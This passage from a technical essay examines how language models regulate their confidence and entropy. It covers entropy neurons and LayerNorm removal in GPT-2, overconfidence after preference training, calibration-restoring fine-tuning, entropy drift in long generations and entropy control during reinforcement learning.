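Entropy neurons work by changing the number that LayerNorm divides by. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* prevented this by replacing the divisor in every LayerNorm of the GPT-2 models with a constant, the divisor's average over a sample of text. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the models, so the replacements were made one at a time while the model trained further on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In GPT-2 Medium, the final LayerNorm's divisor was replaced last, at step 188 of 500, which left the model 312 steps, or about 160 million tokens, to adjust.

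Confidence did not return to its old level. The model's average entropy fell from 2.86 nats to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the printed figure has an extra zero.) The three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect.

The researchers also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps but kept its LayerNorm. On OpenWebText, the LayerNorm-free model's loss was 0.025 nats higher than the control's, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. This result is only about loss, so calibration could still have improved with more training.

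Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of the drop in entropy. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the three neurons' activations with their means lowered entropy by a little over 3%. That is about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the 0.33 nats the model lost when LayerNorm was removed. Mean ablation misses any constant contribution from these neurons, and weaker entropy neurons may also contribute, but the researchers suspect other causes too. Without normalisation, attention and MLP layers receive inputs that vary more in size, which may make them worse at representing uncertainty.

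Another confound is an auxiliary loss that the researchers added to keep training stable, which penalised differences in the size of the residual stream between positions. Entropy neurons work by creating such differences, so the penalty would discourage them even in a model that still had LayerNorm. The control did not have the penalty, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of removing LayerNorm.

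Fine-tuning had side effects of its own. The three neurons had a weaker effect in the control than in the original model, perhaps because fine-tuning had slightly shrunk the effective null space. The paper gives no average entropy for GPT-2 Medium's control, but it does for GPT-2 XL:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy (nats) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.358 | 0.022 |
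| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here, ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy more than fine-tuning without LayerNorm did. Removing the top three entropy neurons from the original GPT-2 XL also shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the shift in the smaller models. The large drop in GPT-2 Medium may therefore not be typical.

Further training left GPT-2 Medium overconfident, which is a little surprising because training on prediction loss should bring average entropy into line with average loss, at least on the training text. The LayerNorm-free model and the control differed in loss by 0.025 nats on OpenWebText and by 0.063 on a filtered sample of the Pile, a more varied collection. The researchers tested the neurons on the Pile sample. If their entropy and calibration figures also come from it, the model may be overconfident partly because the text was less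 familiar.

An accidental result from removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL is more informative about a single forward pass. On the unfiltered Pile, the model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats, compared with 2.4 for the original, although their median losses were almost the same. Nearly all of the difference came from three passages out of 10,000, which contained characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the fine-tuning text. In a passage of computer code, the loss was about 30 nats at the first tab and later exceeded a million.

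A loss that large is impossible with LayerNorm, which gives the normalised stream a nearly fixed length and so caps the logits. This is passive buffering, because LayerNorm's division limits confidence without measuring it. With LayerNorm removed and the weights fixed, nothing else in the network limited the error, which grew as the passage went on.

For ordinary text, the experiment mainly tests whether the network recovers with further training. It provides little evidence about whether the original network detects its own confidence level, because it disables the best-known mechanism for adjusting that level. A network that detected the disturbance might still be unable to correct it.

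### Overconfidence after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually includes training it to favour answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score answers as people would, and the language model is trained to get high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

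Training with RLHF or DPO tends to make models overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after such training and found calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.20 on multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues attribute these errors to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the model may learn to give the preferred answer almost all of the probability. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is right.

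Entropy neurons seem to survive post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons selected in each base model were also among the ten selected in its post-trained version. But the paper compares only weights, so the neurons' activations might differ.

In the earlier example, an entropy neuron that writes a vector of length 4 in the null space gives "cup" a probability of 0.72. If post-training halved the neuron's activation, the length would fall to 2 and the probability would rise to 0.82, with the output weights unchanged. One could test this by running both versions of a model on the same text and replacing the entropy neurons' activations in the post-trained version with those from the base version. The same researchers similarly copied whole internal states from one version to the other to study factual knowledge.

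If the base model's activations restored calibration, post-training would have changed what drives the neurons, perhaps by weakening a sensor or shifting a reference. If the activations were the same in both models, the overconfidence would come from somewhere else, and the neurons would not be counteracting it.

### Restoring calibration from outside

Xiao and colleagues restored much of the lost calibration with a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained each model for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions, minimising the log loss of the correct answer. The version used for their main results restarts the feedback loop of ordinary prediction training, which penalises confident mistakes, and has no term for calibration.

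The calibration error of the DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.195 to 0.024, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 64%. The other three models' calibration errors ended between 0.04 and 0.07. On science questions from a dataset they had not trained on, the four models' calibration errors fell from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07.

A second version trains the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers. This raised Llama's accuracy to 83%, but Xiao and colleagues found that such heavy fine-tuning makes models overconfident again, so they added a correction. The training program sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and moves the confidence towards it. This is a regulator with accuracy as its reference, although it exists only in the training program. With the correction, Llama's calibration error was 0.090. Training with the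 correction alone reduced the error to nearly zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning worked much less well in a follow-up by some of the same researchers. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to the same four models using a dataset of general instructions, then tested them on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the calibration errors.

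| Model | Xiao and colleagues: before | After training on similar questions | Jin and colleagues: before | After training on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.178 | 0.171 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.112 | 0.181 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.335 | 0.204 |

Training on different text made calibration worse in two of the four models. But even when Jin and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions, the calibration errors ended near 0.24 in all four. They may have trained the models further than Xiao and colleagues did, since Vicuna's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points in their experiment but only 1 in the earlier one. If so, the models may have become overconfident by fitting their training questions too closely.

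A single correction to the logit scale did not transfer well either. For Llama, a temperature fitted to multiple-choice questions lowered the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.022, while one fitted to other text raised it to 0.251. Jin and colleagues propose a method that raises entropy as far as possible without increasing the training loss too much. It reduced the calibration error on multiple-choice questions in all four models, even when the training data were general instructions, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The method pushes entropy upwards because these models are usually overconfident, and it has no target for calibration.

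In these experiments, confidence returned only when further training pushed it to change, and only with suitable text and a suitable amount of training. The persistent overconfidence also shows that post-trained models do not keep confidence close to accuracy during a forward pass, though they could still be regulating it towards a set point that post-training has made too high.

### Entropy drift in long generations

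Generating text disturbs a model without changing its weights. The model continues from its own tokens instead of human-written ones, so any odd token it generates becomes part of its later input.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect in 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Given 128 tokens of human text, the models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. For each type of text, the researchers averaged 5,000 continuations and compared the entropy at each step with the model's log loss at the same position in human text. A model with perfect entropy calibration would show no gap, but the gap grew as the continuations got longer, and at high entropies the text became incoherent.

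Larger models were not much better at avoiding this when writing prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the relationship between calibration error and model size with

error ∝ (number of parameters)^s

The average exponent s was about −0.05 for articles and stories, and about −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times larger would reduce the error by about 11% for prose but by half for code. The newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, had somewhat better exponents, about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. Differences in their training data might explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

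Cao and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose a model gets derailed whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training, and its entropy then stays higher by a fixed amount C. If the chance of this is a small number q at each step, the average entropy after t steps is approximately

H_t ≈ H_0 + qtC

With q = 0.001 and C = 2 nats, the average entropy rises by about 0.2 nats over 100 tokens. More training data makes q smaller, at a rate that depends on how common rare tokens are. If the frequency of the *i*th most common token is proportional to 1/i^a, q is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 1/a − 1. For code, a is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33. For prose, a is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because a larger dataset keeps introducing new rare tokens. The predictions roughly match the measurements, but with only three types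 of text, the match could be partly luck.

This drift is evidence against a mechanism that holds average entropy steady over the course of a text. It is much weaker evidence against a set point that depends on context. Text that has turned into nonsense is hard to continue, so high entropy may be the appropriate response to it.

The generated text also contains no calibration error for such a mechanism to detect. When software samples tokens from the model's own probabilities, the average surprisal of those tokens equals the model's average entropy by definition. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the software picks the first 90% of the time, as predicted. The error appears only when the model's probabilities are compared with human text, which the model doesn't have while it generates.

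Developers can reduce the drift from outside the model by lowering the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. Cao and colleagues found that this lowered entropy but raised the log loss on human text, so the model covered less of what people write. Instruction tuning generally also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and in the largest models it pushed entropy below the log loss. The effect of model size varied between families, and Llama 3 gave odd results that Cao and colleagues think may be due to a technical fault.

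They also prove that a correction without this cost is possible in principle. It would change the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose it:

new probability ∝ p^(1+α) × exp(−α × future entropy)

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the text after them would have a total entropy of 10 nats for the first and 12 for the second. With α = 0.1, their probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45, which steers the text away from the less predictable continuation. This would be feedforward control, since it acts before the entropy has risen. The method needs far too much computation to be practical, because it must separately predict future entropy for every candidate token at every step. The proof also assumes that these predictions can be accurate.

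### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Many developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models to reason. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems and receives a reward when a program verifies its answer. RLVR affects confidence very differently from training on prediction loss.

Suppose a model chooses between two options, and the first is right 70% of the time. If the model picks it with probability p, the log loss is lowest at p = 0.7. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is

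0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until p reaches 1, so reward alone pushes the entropy to zero even though the model is still wrong 30% of the time.

Entropy often falls in real training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The guide attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarding successful answers makes them more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives and training has fewer other successes to reinforce. This resembles a steam governor with a part fitted backwards, where a small change in speed causes a larger one.

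*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the entropy collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which come from answers that scored better than expected. The speed of the collapse also depends on how diverse the training problems are, how often training reuses answers from earlier versions of the model, and how far one update is allowed to change a token's probability. The more the entropy collapsed, the worse the models' calibration became. So any mechanisms the models had for adjusting their confidence did not preserve calibration as the weights changed.

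Lower entropy can still come with better answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues found by fitting the results of training runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is average entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. If the formula held for the search agent, the fall from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the improvement available. Researchers disagree about whether entropy itself causes the change in performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that many studies try to prevent collapse, while several others find that lowering entropy helps.

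Entropy can also rise too far. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which the model's choices become so random that noise swamps the signal from the rewards. A fixed entropy bonus doesn't reliably prevent either problem. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a run in which entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after step 200, although the bonus had not changed.

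Researchers have therefore built regulators into the training program, much as in soft actor-critic. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* sets a lower and an upper limit for entropy. The program increases the entropy bonus when entropy falls below the lower limit, reduces it when entropy exceeds the upper limit, and otherwise leaves the bonus unchanged. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) bases its target on the model's entropy at the start of training and varies the bonus with each problem's difficulty.

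*EntroPIC* (2025) uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard design in engineering. At training step n, the program computes the error e(n), which is the target entropy minus the measured entropy, and adjusts how heavily different samples count in training by

u(n) = K_P e(n) + K_I Σ e(i)

where K_P and K_I are constants and the sum runs over all steps so far. Suppose the target is 0.30 nats and the entropy is stuck at 0.25. The first term stays at 0.05 K_P, but the second grows by 0.05 K_I at every step until the entropy moves. This removes the small lasting error that a proportional thermostat leaves.

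Holding the average entropy at a target does not make a model calibrated. In the two-option example, adding an entropy bonus of 0.47H to the reward gives the first option a probability of 0.70, which happens to match how often that option is right. On another question, where the first option is right 90% of the time, the same bonus gives it a probability of only 0.85. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues on different grounds for more selective control, which aims to preserve the entropy accompanying successful answers and reduce the entropy accompanying failed ones.

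After entropy collapses, confidence often doesn't recover with further training if reward is the only objective. The outside controllers can keep entropy up because they measure it and change the training objective. None of this rules out a regulator that works during a forward pass, because reinforcement learning could have changed the regulator's weights too. If a network corrected its confidence on every prediction, lowering its target entropy or weakening the correction would increase its reward.
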